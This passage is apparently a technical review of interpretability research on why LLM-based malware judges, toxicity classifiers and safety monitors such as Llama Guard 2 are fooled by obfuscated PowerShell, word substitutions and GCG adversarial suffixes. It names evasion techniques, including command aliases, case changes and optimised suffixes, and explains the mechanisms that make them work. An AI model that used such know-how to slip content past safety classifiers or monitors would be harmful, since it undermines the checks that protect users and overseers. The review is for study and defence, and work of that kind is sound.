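To patch a token position, a researcher has to know which position in the variant corresponds to it. If `Invoke-WebRequest` takes six tokens and `iwr` takes two, everything after the command shifts by four places. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of corrupted inputs, excludes pairs with different token counts from its patching experiments. The same rule applied to obfuscation would exclude many encodings and structural rewrites and leave mostly small surface changes.

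*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) instead matches spans of text that play the same role, even if their lengths differ. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) matches fixed markers in the two prompts and interpolates between them. For example, if a command occupies positions 10 to 16 in the seed and 10 to 12 in the variant, seed position 13 corresponds to variant position 11. But the midpoints of two spellings may not contain comparable information, and a command assembled from scattered fragments has no single matching span.

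Every input has a final position, so patching there avoids the problem. But it can't show what happened to the evidence at the suspicious command.

### The choice of metric and comparison

The margin is usually a better measure than probability because component contributions add up in the margin. In the erased variant, raising r by 0.7 increases the probability of "malicious" from 27% to 43%. If the researcher has already restored e, the same increase raises the probability only from 98% to 99%, even though the MLPs contribute 0.7 to the margin in both cases.

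Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that oppose the correct answer. In an example from Zhang and Nanda, the correct name had a probability of only 3% in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. Measuring probability therefore missed one of two heads known to oppose the correct name, while measuring the margin between the names detected both.

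The margin can overstate recovery because a patch that simply damages the model may bring the two label scores closer together. In either toy variant, moving the margin from −1 to 0 would count as 18% recovery, even if the patch had restored no evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' scores separately.

Results also depend on the comparison input. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the importance of MLPs around layer 16 when they corrupted a fact by adding random noise to its tokens, but a much weaker peak when they substituted another real fact. They suspect the noise disrupts the model's normal processing. Obfuscation experiments can avoid this problem because the obfuscated variant is a real input.

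A seed and its variant differ in formatting as well as in how the model handles danger. So to identify the evidence heads, a researcher should compare the seed with a harmless version that keeps the same layout, and then test those heads on the variant.

Rescue experiments also need controls. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied prompts in which a suggested answer led models to change a correct answer. Restoring three selected heads reversed 17 of 76 such changes, but restoring three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. When the heads that the paper calls "writers" were frozen, restoring the random heads reversed only 3, so much of their effect had depended on the writers.

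*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses random heads as one control and activity from a mismatched prompt as another. For obfuscation, the mismatched prompt could be an unrelated malicious script. If its activity restores the verdict as well as the original command's activity does, the patch carries a general signal of danger instead of details of that command. Activity from a harmless script shouldn't restore the verdict.

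### From result patterns to outcomes

Even a clean rescue by the MLP patch doesn't show whether the MLPs overwrote the evidence of danger or only outweighed it. In the earlier three-number model, danger lay along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the margin along (0.6, −0.5, 0.8). If the MLPs overwrite the evidence by adding (−3, 0, −4), they lower both the danger feature and the margin by 5. If they outweigh it by adding (0, 10, 0), they lower the margin by 5 but leave the danger feature intact. Both changes give r = −5, and patching r reverses both. Reading the danger feature after the MLPs can distinguish them.

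The table combines the interventions with that reading. It assumes the evidence heads have passed the controls and all measurements are taken at the final position. If a reader finds the evidence at the suspicious command but not at the final position, the first row means the attention heads did not copy it forward.

| Seed's evidence patched into variant | Seed's MLP output patched into variant | Evidence removed from variant, MLPs recomputed | Danger feature after the MLPs | Outcome supported |
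|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues the verdict | Little effect | Little effect | Absent | Erased before the MLPs |
| No effect | Rescues the verdict | Varies | Absent | Erased: overwritten by the MLPs |
| No effect | Rescues the verdict | Margin falls | Present | Rerouted: outweighed |
| No effect | Rescues the verdict | Little effect | Present | Rerouted: ignored |
| No effect | Rescues the verdict | Margin rises | Present | Rerouted: reversed |
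| Partial recovery | Partial recovery | Varies | Weakened | A mixture of erasure and rerouting |

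## Intervention evidence from a PowerShell malware classifier

Fetterman's *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, the source of the `iwr` example, most directly addresses whether obfuscation erases evidence of danger. Fetterman located attention heads that carry this evidence in plain scripts, then examined what those heads and the MLPs do when rewriting a script flips the classifier's verdict. Fetterman concludes that the evidence survives the rewrite but the MLPs reverse its effect. The results make rerouting a more likely explanation for these flips than erasure, but they don't establish that the MLPs reverse the evidence's effect.

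### Two sibling models and 293 pairs of scripts

Fetterman, a security researcher at Cisco, compared Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both are chat models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, which Foundation AI's *Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct* model card lists as the base model. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, describe how Cisco trained that base model further on about 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, then turned the result into a chat model by training it on instructions and human preferences.

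The two chat models share a tokenizer and an architecture, so every head in one has a counterpart in the other. Cisco trained Foundation-Sec for general security knowledge, not specifically to classify PowerShell, as Fetterman points out in a summary for Cisco. Both models act as LLM judges here.

The scripts came from an existing collection of 2,556 labelled examples. Fetterman paired malicious scripts with harmless ones of similar length that contained the same suspicious command. Administrators also download files and run encoded commands, so a good classifier has to look beyond the command itself. A head that only detects `DownloadFile` should respond about equally to both scripts in a pair.

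Of 380 candidate pairs, Fetterman kept the 293 in which the classifier had labeled both scripts correctly. These pairs contain only 456 different scripts, so some scripts appear in more than one pair and the pairs aren't fully independent. Filtering for correct labels makes the effect of an intervention easier to interpret, but it also excludes the scripts that were hardest to classify.

### The heads that carry the evidence

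Fetterman numbers layers and heads from zero, so L0H11 is head 11 in the first layer. It stood out in the initial search as an early detector. The evidence then reached the verdict through a few heads in Layer 12, mainly L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28.

In the main test, Fetterman patched those four Layer 12 heads across all 293 pairs. The average margin fell from 4.71 to 0.89, and 87 verdicts flipped. For a single script, the same fall would lower the probability of "malicious" from 99% to 71%. Patching only the route from L0H11 to three of the four heads lowered the margin by about 3.6 and also flipped 87 verdicts.

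The averages hide large differences between commands. The table gives the results for the four heads.

| Command in both scripts | Pairs | Average change in margin | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DownloadFile` | 146 | −5.05 | 16% |
| `DownloadString` | 43 | −4.12 | 51% |
| `FromBase64String` | 35 | −1.29 | 34% |
| `IEX` | 25 | −3.48 | 44% |
| `Invoke-WebRequest` | 19 | −1.86 | 47% |
| `Invoke-Expression` | 18 | −1.66 | 56% |
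| `-EncodedCommand` | 7 | −1.27 | 0% |

The half of the pairs that involve `DownloadFile` account for most of the average fall in margin. Across the other 147 pairs, the margin fell by only 2.6 on average, yet 44% of the verdicts flipped. The `DownloadFile` scripts presumably started with much larger margins, so even a fall of 5 usually left them on the malicious side. For `Invoke-WebRequest`, the command in the `iwr` example, the four heads contribute a modest amount, so a similarly modest opposing contribution would outweigh them.

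The reported margin also doesn't match the stated direction of the patches. Fetterman describes them as carrying activity from the malicious script into the harmless one. A harmless script that the model labels correctly starts with a negative margin, and activity from a malicious script should raise it. The reported margin starts at 4.71 and falls, as it would if the patches had carried activity from the harmless script into the malicious one.

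A patch in that direction tests whether the heads are necessary, as *How to think about activation patching* notes, but the paper also calls the route sufficient. If the numbers are right and the description is wrong, the experiment still shows that these heads carry much of the difference between malicious and harmless scripts that use the same commands. It doesn't show that their activity is enough to produce a malicious verdict. The heads also aren't strictly necessary for most scripts, since 206 of the 293 verdicts didn't flip.

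It is less clear what the heads respond to. A head in Layer 0 reads vectors that describe only individual tokens, so L0H11 can detect a web address or a file name but can't yet represent what the script does. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) reports attention heads that rely on such surface cues in a film-review classifier. Those heads attended to actors' names that had become associated with good or bad reviews, and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole text. Fetterman's pairing controls for the suspicious command but can't control for every other token that tends to appear in malware.

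### The same layer in Llama

Llama uses much of the same route. L0H11 appeared in 14 of the 18 pairs that Fetterman used to search for Llama's route, and Layer 12 was again the main late layer. The leading head in that layer was L12H28 instead of L12H15.

Llama's evidence was also spread over more heads. On a matched set of 74 pairs, patching the smallest route flipped 24 of Foundation-Sec's verdicts and 11 of Llama's. Patching a broader bundle of heads flipped about 25 of Foundation-Sec's and 36 of Llama's. Fetterman concludes that Foundation-Sec inherited the route and that fine-tuning concentrated it in fewer heads.

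Patching a comparable group of late heads removed a larger share of the margin in Foundation-Sec than in Llama, although the raw drop was larger in Llama. Foundation-Sec's margin fell by 3.82, about four-fifths of the 4.71 it had on the larger set of pairs. Llama's fell by 5.45, about two-thirds of its average of 8.15 on malicious scripts. The comparison is rough because the sets of scripts differ, but it fits the idea that Foundation-Sec depends more heavily on these few heads.

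### Nineteen misses in 153 variants

The evasion benchmark starts from malicious PowerShell samples that Foundation-Sec labels correctly. Fetterman rewrote them without changing what they do and checked that web addresses, targets and arguments stayed the same. The first group has 44 variants that use direct substitutions such as aliases, the second has 46 that rebuild commands or strings at run time, and the third has 63 that change only letter case.

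| Rewrite | Variants | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Invoke-WebRequest` replaced by its alias | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| `DownloadString` called indirectly | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| `Invoke-Expression` assembled by string formatting | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| `Invoke-Expression` in alternating case | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| `Invoke-Expression` in lower case | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| `IEX`, its alias, in mixed case | 4 | 4 | 0 |
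| All other rewrites | 127 | 0 | 0 |

Foundation-Sec missed 12% of the variants overall. If the misses were random, the chance of missing all four variants in a given group would be about 1 in 4,000. Foundation-Sec missed all four in four groups, so the type of rewrite matters.

The size of each weakness is much less certain. Four misses out of four give a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 100% for the true miss rate, even if the four scripts are a fair sample. Rewrites that never caused a miss were also often tested on small groups, and zero misses out of four is compatible with a miss rate of up to 60%. The groups are strong enough evidence for Fetterman's purpose, which is to identify counterexamples and priorities for further testing, not to estimate how often attackers would succeed.

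The whole benchmark gives much stronger evidence of a difference between the models than any one group does. Foundation-Sec failed in all 19 cases where the models disagreed. If either model were equally likely to fail and the cases were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about once in 260,000 times. A completely one-sided split in a single group of four would occur once in eight times. The cases aren't independent, since several variants can come from one seed, but the overall difference is unlikely to be chance.

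Llama might have avoided these misses simply because its margins started higher. On the matched set, its average malicious margin was 8.15, more than twice Foundation-Sec's 3.75. A rewrite that lowered both models' margins by 4 points would leave Llama's average at 4.15 and Foundation-Sec's at −0.25. The number of misses would then differ sharply even though both margins had fallen equally. Comparing how far each model's margin fell on each variant would better test whether fine-tuning made the model more sensitive.

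Llama may also be biased towards answering "malicious". On the matched 74 pairs it was right 95.3% of the time and Foundation-Sec 100%, and most of Llama's errors were on harmless scripts. Foundation-Sec's perfect score would be guaranteed if Fetterman selected these pairs, like those in the larger set, on the basis that the model had labelled them correctly. Still, a model that raises more false alarms should miss fewer obfuscated attacks. Llama's perfect record on the alias and letter-case variants doesn't show that it recognises their danger more accurately than Foundation-Sec, because the benchmark contains no harmless scripts rewritten in the same ways.

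### What changes inside the model

Fetterman reports that the late attention heads still fire on the `iwr` variants the classifier missed, as they do on the seeds. The change comes from the MLPs in Layers 0 to 12. Just before Layer 13, their combined effect changes a push towards "malicious" into one towards "benign". For the variants that assemble `Invoke-Expression` from a formatted string, Fetterman describes the MLPs as adding a competing signal that overrides the heads.

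Those two descriptions differ because a competing signal would outweigh the evidence without reversing it. Most of these MLPs cannot reverse the evidence from the Layer 12 heads, because the MLPs in Layers 0 to 11 finish before those heads produce anything. Within each layer of Llama, the attention heads write to the residual stream before the MLP reads it, so the Layer 12 MLP is the only one of the 13 that can react to those heads before the point where Fetterman takes the reading.

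In the earlier formula r = g × e + s, let e be the heads' contribution to the reading and r the Layer 12 MLP's, so that g measures how strongly this MLP reacts to the heads. Then:

reading before Layer 13 = (1 + g) × e + s + everything else

The MLPs in Layers 0 to 11 belong to "everything else", which doesn't depend on e, so they can lower the reading but can't change the sign in front of e. The heads' evidence would count towards "benign" only if g were below −1, which means the Layer 12 MLP would have to more than cancel the heads' contribution. Fetterman finds instead that the MLP effect is spread across Layers 0 to 12 and that no single MLP explains it, which fits outweighing better than a change of sign.

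Reversal is still possible at an earlier stage. All 13 MLPs come after the attention heads of Layer 0, so each can read L0H11's output. The MLPs might convert that early evidence into a push towards "benign" while the Layer 12 heads continue to push towards "malicious". To test this, a researcher could remove L0H11's contribution from a missed variant and let the MLPs recompute. The reading should rise if the MLPs were reversing the early evidence and fall if they were only outweighing it.

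The negative reading also doesn't show whether the evidence is still available just before Layer 13. Suppose the heads add 2 along the malicious direction and the MLPs subtract 5, for a reading of −3. The residual stream holds only the total, so a later layer that reads this direction can't separate out the heads' contribution. But if harmless scripts written with `iwr` get 0 from the heads and −5 from the MLPs, their reading is −5. A threshold of −4 would separate the two groups, and the evidence would be present but outweighed. If harmless and malicious variants both had readings of −3, the MLPs would have overwritten the evidence along that direction. Deciding between these cases requires readings from harmless scripts with the same rewrite.

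A patching result for the formatted-string variants is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Fetterman reports that all four variants flipped under patching and cites this as a sign that the attention heads still respond to the malicious content, but doesn't specify in that sentence which activity replaced which. If patching the variant's head activity into a harmless script changed the verdict to malicious, the heads would still carry the evidence. If patching the seed's head activity into the variant restored the malicious verdict, the result would suggest that the variant's heads had lost some of that evidence.

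The main evidence against erasure is therefore that the heads respond on the missed variants, though this concerns the stage before the MLPs combine with them. If a rewrite had simply hidden the danger from the model, those heads should not have responded. The MLPs push in the opposite direction, which explains why the verdict could flip anyway.

### Why the tokenizer can't explain the difference

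Some misses occur when a rewrite changes only letter case, leaving the command, its position and its arguments the same. The change alters the tokens the classifier receives, but Llama receives the same altered tokens and labels the variants correctly. Fetterman infers that fine-tuning must have changed how the MLPs transform those tokens.

The inference is plausible but too narrow, because further training can also change the starting vectors of tokens and the attention heads that read them. Because the models have the same architecture, a researcher could copy Llama's MLP weights for Layers 0 to 12 into Foundation-Sec and test the missed variants again. If the misses disappeared and performance on plain scripts held up, that would suggest that the MLPs were responsible. A failure would be less informative, since the transplanted weights might not work with the rest of the model.

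### A new prompt moves the failures

Fetterman also tried a prompt that told the model to judge the script's overall purpose instead of individual constructs. With this prompt, the model correctly classified all four `iwr` scripts it had missed. The weights and scripts were unchanged, which rules out that the model missed them because it hadn't learned what `iwr` means.

With the new prompt, Foundation-Sec missed 12 of the 43 case variants that didn't use `IEX`, up from 5. It missed all four lower-case variants of `Invoke-Expression`, up from one, and began to miss some variants of `DownloadString`. Including the four `iwr` variants, its misses rose from 9 to 12. Fetterman warns in a summary for Cisco that a prompt can redistribute failures without making the model more robust overall. Llama missed nothing under any of the prompts.

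This result fits rerouting, since new instructions could change how much weight the model gives to evidence it already has. But the prompt can also affect which features form, so the evidence might have been weak under the original prompt and strong under the new one. Comparing the late heads' activity on the same four `iwr` variants under both prompts would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads' activity barely changed while the MLPs' opposition shrank, the case for rerouting would be considerably stronger.

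### The probe finds the heads' own output

Fetterman proposes a linear probe as a low-compute way to monitor the model after fine-tuning. The probe reads the residual stream just before Layer 13 and predicts how much each of the four Layer 12 heads contributes along the direction from benign to malicious. On 206 plain malicious scripts, its predictions correlated with the true contributions at 0.80 to 0.87, depending on the head.

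The probe's success is unsurprising because the residual stream at that point already includes the output of the four heads, so the probe only has to recover part of a sum from the sum. If everything else in the stream stayed constant across scripts, the correlation would be 1. A correlation of 0.87 means the probe accounts for about 76% of the variation in a head's contribution, and 0.80 means 64%.

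Fetterman also fitted the probe only on malicious scripts, so it wasn't trained to distinguish them from harmless ones, and none of these scripts was obfuscated. The correlations therefore show that the heads' contributions are easy to read on plain scripts, but not that evidence survives in the `iwr` variants.

The probe could still serve its intended purpose of finding families of commands that Foundation-Sec and Llama represent differently, but its record there is mixed. Predictions from Llama's activity correlated at only 0.41 with how strongly Foundation-Sec's margin depended on the heads, which accounts for 17% of the variation between scripts. Fetterman accepts that this is too noisy to rank individual scripts and recommends averaging over each family, but there are only seven families on which to test that advice.

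Predictions were better for how much a script's internal representation changes when its suspicious command disappears, with a correlation of 0.83. These predictions cover only the size of the change, and a large change can favour either verdict.

### The token sign test

To find the direction of the command's effect, Fetterman replaced its token vectors with the average vector over the model's vocabulary and measured the change in the malicious margin. A fall in the margin means the command was supporting the malicious verdict, and a rise means the command was suppressing it.

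Removing `Invoke-WebRequest` raised Foundation-Sec's margin by 1.13 on average but lowered Llama's by 1.60. No other family showed a large rise in Foundation-Sec together with a clear fall in Llama. A larger margin doesn't change the sign of an effect, so Llama's larger margins alone can't explain this difference, though they could explain the difference in the number of missed variants. The opposite effects are the study's best evidence that the two models use the command differently.

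The evidence is still limited. Foundation-Sec's margin rose for 14 of the 19 scripts in the family. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The average token vector also never appears in a real script, so some of the change may come from disrupting the model.

The result also doesn't explain the `iwr` misses by itself. If the full command suppresses the malicious verdict, replacing it should make the script look more dangerous. Removing the command from a script with a margin of 4.71 would raise the margin to 5.84. Something else would then have to lower it by more than 5.84 points for the script with the alias to get a benign verdict.

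Fetterman recognises this and suggests that the alias also disrupts evidence from the surrounding context, such as the web address and arguments. The paper calls this "loss or inversion" of the contextual evidence. Loss would be a form of erasure, so even Fetterman's account of the strongest case does not rule out erasure. The alias could also weaken the evidence before it reaches the late heads, and the MLPs could then outweigh what remains.

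The sign test flagged one family that did fail, `Invoke-WebRequest`, without needing any obfuscated variants. But that family accounts for only 4 of the 19 misses. `Invoke-Expression` and `IEX` account for 13, and the test flagged neither. The other two came from scripts linked to `FromBase64String`. Since four of the seven families had at least one miss, choosing a family at random would have found a failing one 57% of the time.

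The test may miss the other failures because it measures the effect of removing a command. Writing `Invoke-Expression` in alternating case replaces the command's usual tokens with unusual ones, and the MLPs may react to those tokens in a way that a neutral average can't trigger. Substituting the alias or altered spelling directly would test this, but the method would then lose its main advantage, which is that it doesn't need obfuscated inputs.

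### Did fine-tuning cause the rerouting?

Fetterman proposes that security training kept Llama's existing route but attached new meanings to the full spellings of commands. Those associations help the model with ordinary scripts but mislead it when the spelling changes. Other research makes the first part of this explanation credible.

Fetterman cites *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compared circuits during fine-tuning on five kinds of mathematics problem. A circuit here is the set of components and connections that matter most for a task. The researchers estimated each connection's importance with a fast approximation to patching and kept the top 5%. In the three tasks they highlight, connections changed two to three times as much as components. The early layers changed little, and most new components appeared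 in the middle and later layers.

Foundation-Sec shows a similar pattern, with the same early head as Llama and a different leading head in Layer 12. Part of the contrast between connections and components may come from how they are counted, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its important connections does. The mathematics models were also trained directly on the task under study, which they initially did badly. Cisco didn't train Foundation-Sec on PowerShell labels, and Llama could already classify the scripts well.

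In a closer parallel, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (*Feature Drift*, 2026) asked whether chat training creates new features or changes when old ones activate. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The autoencoders described the chat models' activity only 7% to 8% less well. But where the base and chat models' internal states differed substantially, only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same.

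*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also found that raw activity stayed closely aligned after fine-tuning while the autoencoder features shifted. Low feature overlap is weak evidence by itself, because small changes in wording also disturb these features. Galichin and colleagues intervened on the features. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they used the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests to approximate the model's refusal direction. Removing this direction lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%.

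When Galichin and colleagues instead selected 64 features by their response to harmful requests in the base model, removing them lowered the share only to about 70%. The two sets had just five features in common. Chat training had apparently connected harmful requests to existing features that had mostly responded to something else. If security training did the same in Foundation-Sec, features that once responded the same way to `iwr` and `Invoke-WebRequest` might now respond differently to them, even though the heads that carry the evidence hardly changed. Galichin and colleagues didn't study obfuscation, so their work shows only that fine-tuning can produce this kind of change.

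Fetterman's comparison doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Unlike the Llama chat model, Foundation-Sec was trained on billions of tokens of security text and then received Cisco's chat training instead of Meta's. Weerawardhena and colleagues tried not to teach the model new security knowledge during chat training, so its associations with particular commands more likely came from the security text. But the cause might instead be Meta's chat training, which could have made Llama unusually robust to changes in spelling.

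A general loss of coding ability is a less likely cause, because Foundation-Sec scored within 3 percentage points of Llama's chat model on a coding test. However, that test uses Python and may be a poor measure of PowerShell ability.

Testing the two base models could separate the possibilities. Neither follows instructions reliably, but Kassianik and colleagues tested them on security questions by putting five worked examples in the prompt, and the same approach could work for labelling scripts. If Cisco's base model missed the `iwr` variants and Meta's didn't, training on security text would be the likely cause. If neither missed them, the likely cause would be Cisco's chat training. If both missed them, Foundation-Sec would have inherited the weakness along with the route, and Meta's chat training would have removed the weakness from Llama.

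## Intervention evidence from toxicity and safety classifiers

A toxicity classifier labels online comments as toxic or harmless, a task similar to that of Fetterman's malware judges. Very small changes to a comment can fool it. One such model correctly labelled "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but labelled the sentence harmless when "terms" replaced "observations". The insult hadn't changed, so it seems unlikely that the new word hid it.

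The example comes from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, in which Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the attention heads that such attacks exploit.

### Removing one head at a time

Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small models with 144 attention heads each, on the Jigsaw and ToxiGen datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements GPT-3 wrote about minority groups. The researchers then attacked each classifier, using its gradients to choose replacement words, and collected the inputs on which the attack succeeded. Accuracy on these inputs was close to zero.

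Next they set each head's output to zero, one head at a time, and measured accuracy on those inputs again. On Jigsaw, removing L6H1 raised RoBERTa's accuracy by 70.4 percentage points, and removing L9H5 raised BERT's by 50.5. Removing the same two heads also helped most on ToxiGen, but restored only about 24 points. In Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model tested on ToxiGen, removing one head restored at most 37.3 points. For BERT and RoBERTa, removing heads chosen on half of the attacked inputs worked almost as well on the other half.

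A rescue like this looks like strong evidence against erasure. Patching in activity from a seed can supply evidence that the variant lacks, but setting a head to zero adds nothing from the seed. If the classifier then labels the variant toxic, the rest of the model must apparently have used evidence of toxicity from the variant itself. In the earlier toy circuit, ablation likewise rescued only the rerouted variant.

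The argument works only for inputs whose classification flipped from toxic to harmless. It also fails if removing the head pushes every input towards "toxic".

### On Jigsaw, most flips ran the other way

The attack also made harmless comments look toxic. In one case, changing "USA" to "us" in a complaint about the immigration system was enough. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked Jigsaw comments were toxic, yet the attack succeeded on 5,026 comments against BERT and 2,415 against RoBERTa. At least 88% of the successes against BERT and 76% of those against RoBERTa must therefore have involved harmless comments.

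Correcting a false alarm doesn't require evidence of danger. A classifier that always answered "harmless" would score at least 88% on BERT's attacked comments and 76% on RoBERTa's. After the researchers removed the five most exploited heads, BERT and RoBERTa scored 85% and 77%.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga don't split these results by class, but another of their experiments makes it possible to estimate the split. They removed the top two heads and varied the share of toxic inputs, p, from 10% to 90%. If t is the percentage of attacked toxic inputs that the removal rescues, and h the percentage of attacked harmless ones, then

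points restored = p × t + (1 − p) × h

For BERT on Jigsaw, the gain fell from 66.5 points when 10% of the inputs were toxic to 7.3 points when 90% were. These two results give h ≈ 74 and t ≈ 0, and the results for intermediate shares of toxic inputs lie close to the same line. The table gives the estimates for all four classifiers.

| Classifier | Attacked toxic inputs rescued | Attacked harmless inputs rescued |
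|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | about 0% | 74% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | about 0% | 97% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14% | 34% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 40% | 26% |

The large gains on Jigsaw came almost entirely from correcting false alarms, so they are not evidence that signs of toxicity survived in the toxic comments the classifiers missed.

They also don't show that the attack erased those signs. Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that L9H5 and L6H1 detect toxicity in the Jigsaw classifiers, and removing a detector is unlikely to help a model classify toxic comments it has missed. The researchers also ranked heads by their average effect on a mostly harmless set, so a head that suppressed evidence in the few toxic comments could easily have ranked low.

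The same imbalance makes the removal look less damaging than it is. On ordinary Jigsaw comments, 92% of them harmless, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. When 90% of the comments were toxic, it lowered BERT's accuracy by 19 points and RoBERTa's by 37. RoBERTa's accuracy on the different test sets implies that it originally caught about 63% of toxic comments and would catch only about 21% without the two heads.

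### Rescues in both directions on ToxiGen

About half of the ToxiGen statements were toxic, so these runs address the question more directly. Removing two of RoBERTa's attention heads restored the toxic label for roughly 40% of the toxic statements that the model had missed under attack.

A simple bias could explain part of this. On unaltered text, removing the same heads slightly improved RoBERTa's accuracy when most statements were toxic and lowered it when most were harmless. Furniturewala and Zubiaga infer that L6H1 biases this classifier towards "non-toxic". If such a bias lowered every margin by 0.5, removing it would correct the classification of any toxic variant with a margin between −0.5 and 0, even if the danger feature had disappeared.

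But a constant bias would shift every margin in the same direction. Removing it could correct missed toxic statements or false alarms, but not both, unless later layers responded to the change differently for different inputs. RoBERTa's rescues included both kinds of error, so the effect of these heads must have depended on the input.

Removing two heads from BERT restored the toxic verdict for a smaller share of the missed variants, 14%, but this result is harder to attribute to a general shift towards "toxic". On unaltered text, removing the heads lowered accuracy by about 2 points on toxic statements and raised it by about 1 point on harmless ones, so the heads slightly favour "toxic" overall. On the recovered variants, they had apparently pushed the verdict towards "harmless", which fits rerouting better than erasure.

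If the attack moves inputs only just past the threshold, almost any disturbance to the model could move some of them back, which could explain rescues in both directions. Removing randomly chosen heads would show how many rescues to expect from disturbance alone.

A stronger test would check whether toxic variants score higher than harmless ones after the heads are removed. After the removal, RoBERTa still labelled about 74% of the attacked harmless statements toxic, compared with 40% of the attacked toxic ones. This comparison is biased against the classifier because the set contains only its mistakes, so a fair test would also include the attacks that failed.

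The substitutions may also have removed some evidence from the text. The replacements chosen to fool BERT also flipped Llama Guard 2's verdict on 42% of toxic ToxiGen statements, and those chosen to fool RoBERTa flipped 31%. Since the attacks didn't target Llama Guard, some probably weakened the toxic content or removed words that several models rely on. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guard models often depend too heavily on particular keywords. If a keyword was a classifier's only evidence, replacing it would erase that evidence, even if a person would still find the sentence toxic.

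### An early head in Llama Guard 2

Removing head L1H29 raised Llama Guard 2's accuracy on attacked statements from 3.3% to 40.6%. This result isn't split by class either, and in this case there is no experiment we can use to estimate the split. The researchers attacked 2,000 statements and succeeded on 1,609. If half of the 2,000 were toxic, either label would be correct for between 38% and 62% of the successes, so a model that always gave the same answer could match the 40.6% accuracy.

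However, a complete collapse to one answer is unlikely, because when the researchers removed each head in turn on unaltered statements, L1H29 wasn't among the ten whose removal did the most damage. They didn't measure how much the proposed defence reduces accuracy on unaltered text, so a smaller shift towards one label is still possible.

Before any attack, Llama Guard 2 labelled only 69% of ToxiGen statements correctly, or about 1,380 out of 2,000. Yet 1,609 attacks were counted as successes, so at least about 220 of them, and possibly as many as 620, involved statements the model had already mislabelled. Correcting one of those mistakes is not evidence of what the rewrite did. If the researchers counted successes the same way for BERT and RoBERTa, up to about a quarter of the successful ToxiGen attacks on those models could also involve statements they had already mislabelled.

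The rescues in Llama Guard 2 overlap heavily too. Removing five heads one at a time restored between 20 and 37 points each, which adds up to 145, but removing all five together restored only 40. The heads might belong to one pathway, or the same fragile statements might respond to several different disturbances.

L1H29's position is a more basic problem for concluding from the rescue that the evidence survived. This head is in the second of 32 layers, whereas the ten most important heads for unaltered text are in Layers 7 to 14, so removing it changes the input to all ten. The attack might have used L1H29 to stop those heads from forming evidence of toxicity. In that case, the variant's words would still contain the information the model needed, but the evidence feature would have been missing when the attack flipped the verdict and would form only after L1H29 was removed.

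Furniturewala and Zubiaga treat the heads used by the attack as a separate circuit because none of the top ten is in the top ten for unaltered text. The lack of overlap would favour rerouting if the usual evidence heads stayed active during the attack. The lists alone can't establish whether they did, and half of the exploited heads are in Layers 12 to 31, close to or after the usual ones. Measuring the danger feature in Layers 7 to 14 before removing anything would be a better test.

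### A signal that starts in the suffix

An optimised suffix adds tokens after the original text without changing it, which makes the source of the opposing signal easier to locate. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* (ICML 2026) examined this attack in four BERT-family classifiers. The suffixes came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses a model's gradients to search for increasingly effective suffix tokens.

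Activation patching and a faster approximation to it showed the same two stages in every classifier. The early MLPs build up a signal at the suffix positions, and attention then carries it to the rest of the text. The signal affects other positions through the attention keys at the suffix, which help determine how strongly those positions attend to the suffix.

Separate attacks converged on the same small set of MLP neurons. Readable adversarial text based on interpretations of these neurons also fooled NemoGuard safety monitors about ten times larger. The gibberish in a GCG suffix therefore seems to activate features that ordinary words can also activate. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that optimised tokens in a code comment flip far more verdicts than random ones.

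The result makes added counter-evidence a likely part of the explanation, because the suffix creates a new signal that starts away from the words that make the text dangerous. But the same circuit could also weaken the original evidence. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so attention to the suffix leaves less for the rest of the text.

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a threatening phrase worth 5 units of evidence, so the phrase contributes 4 units. A suffix then takes 60% of the attention, which shrinks the phrase's share proportionally to 32% and its contribution to 1.6 units. If the suffix is worth −3 units, it contributes −1.8, and the total is −0.2. The total would have stayed positive with only the loss of attention (1.6) or only the counter-evidence (2.2).

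In a BERT-style model, the suffix could also overwrite evidence at the dangerous words by changing their vectors, because every position can attend to every other. In a chat model such as Llama, each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so a suffix can't change the vectors for the request before it. It can only affect what later positions take from those vectors. Work on chat models, including *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), has focused on how suffixes capture attention.

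The two-stage circuit in the BERT-family classifiers is compatible with outweighing, overwriting or a mixture of the two. Resetting the suffix neurons to their usual values might restore the verdict in any of these cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to compare the danger feature at the original words with and without the suffix.

### Detection by absence

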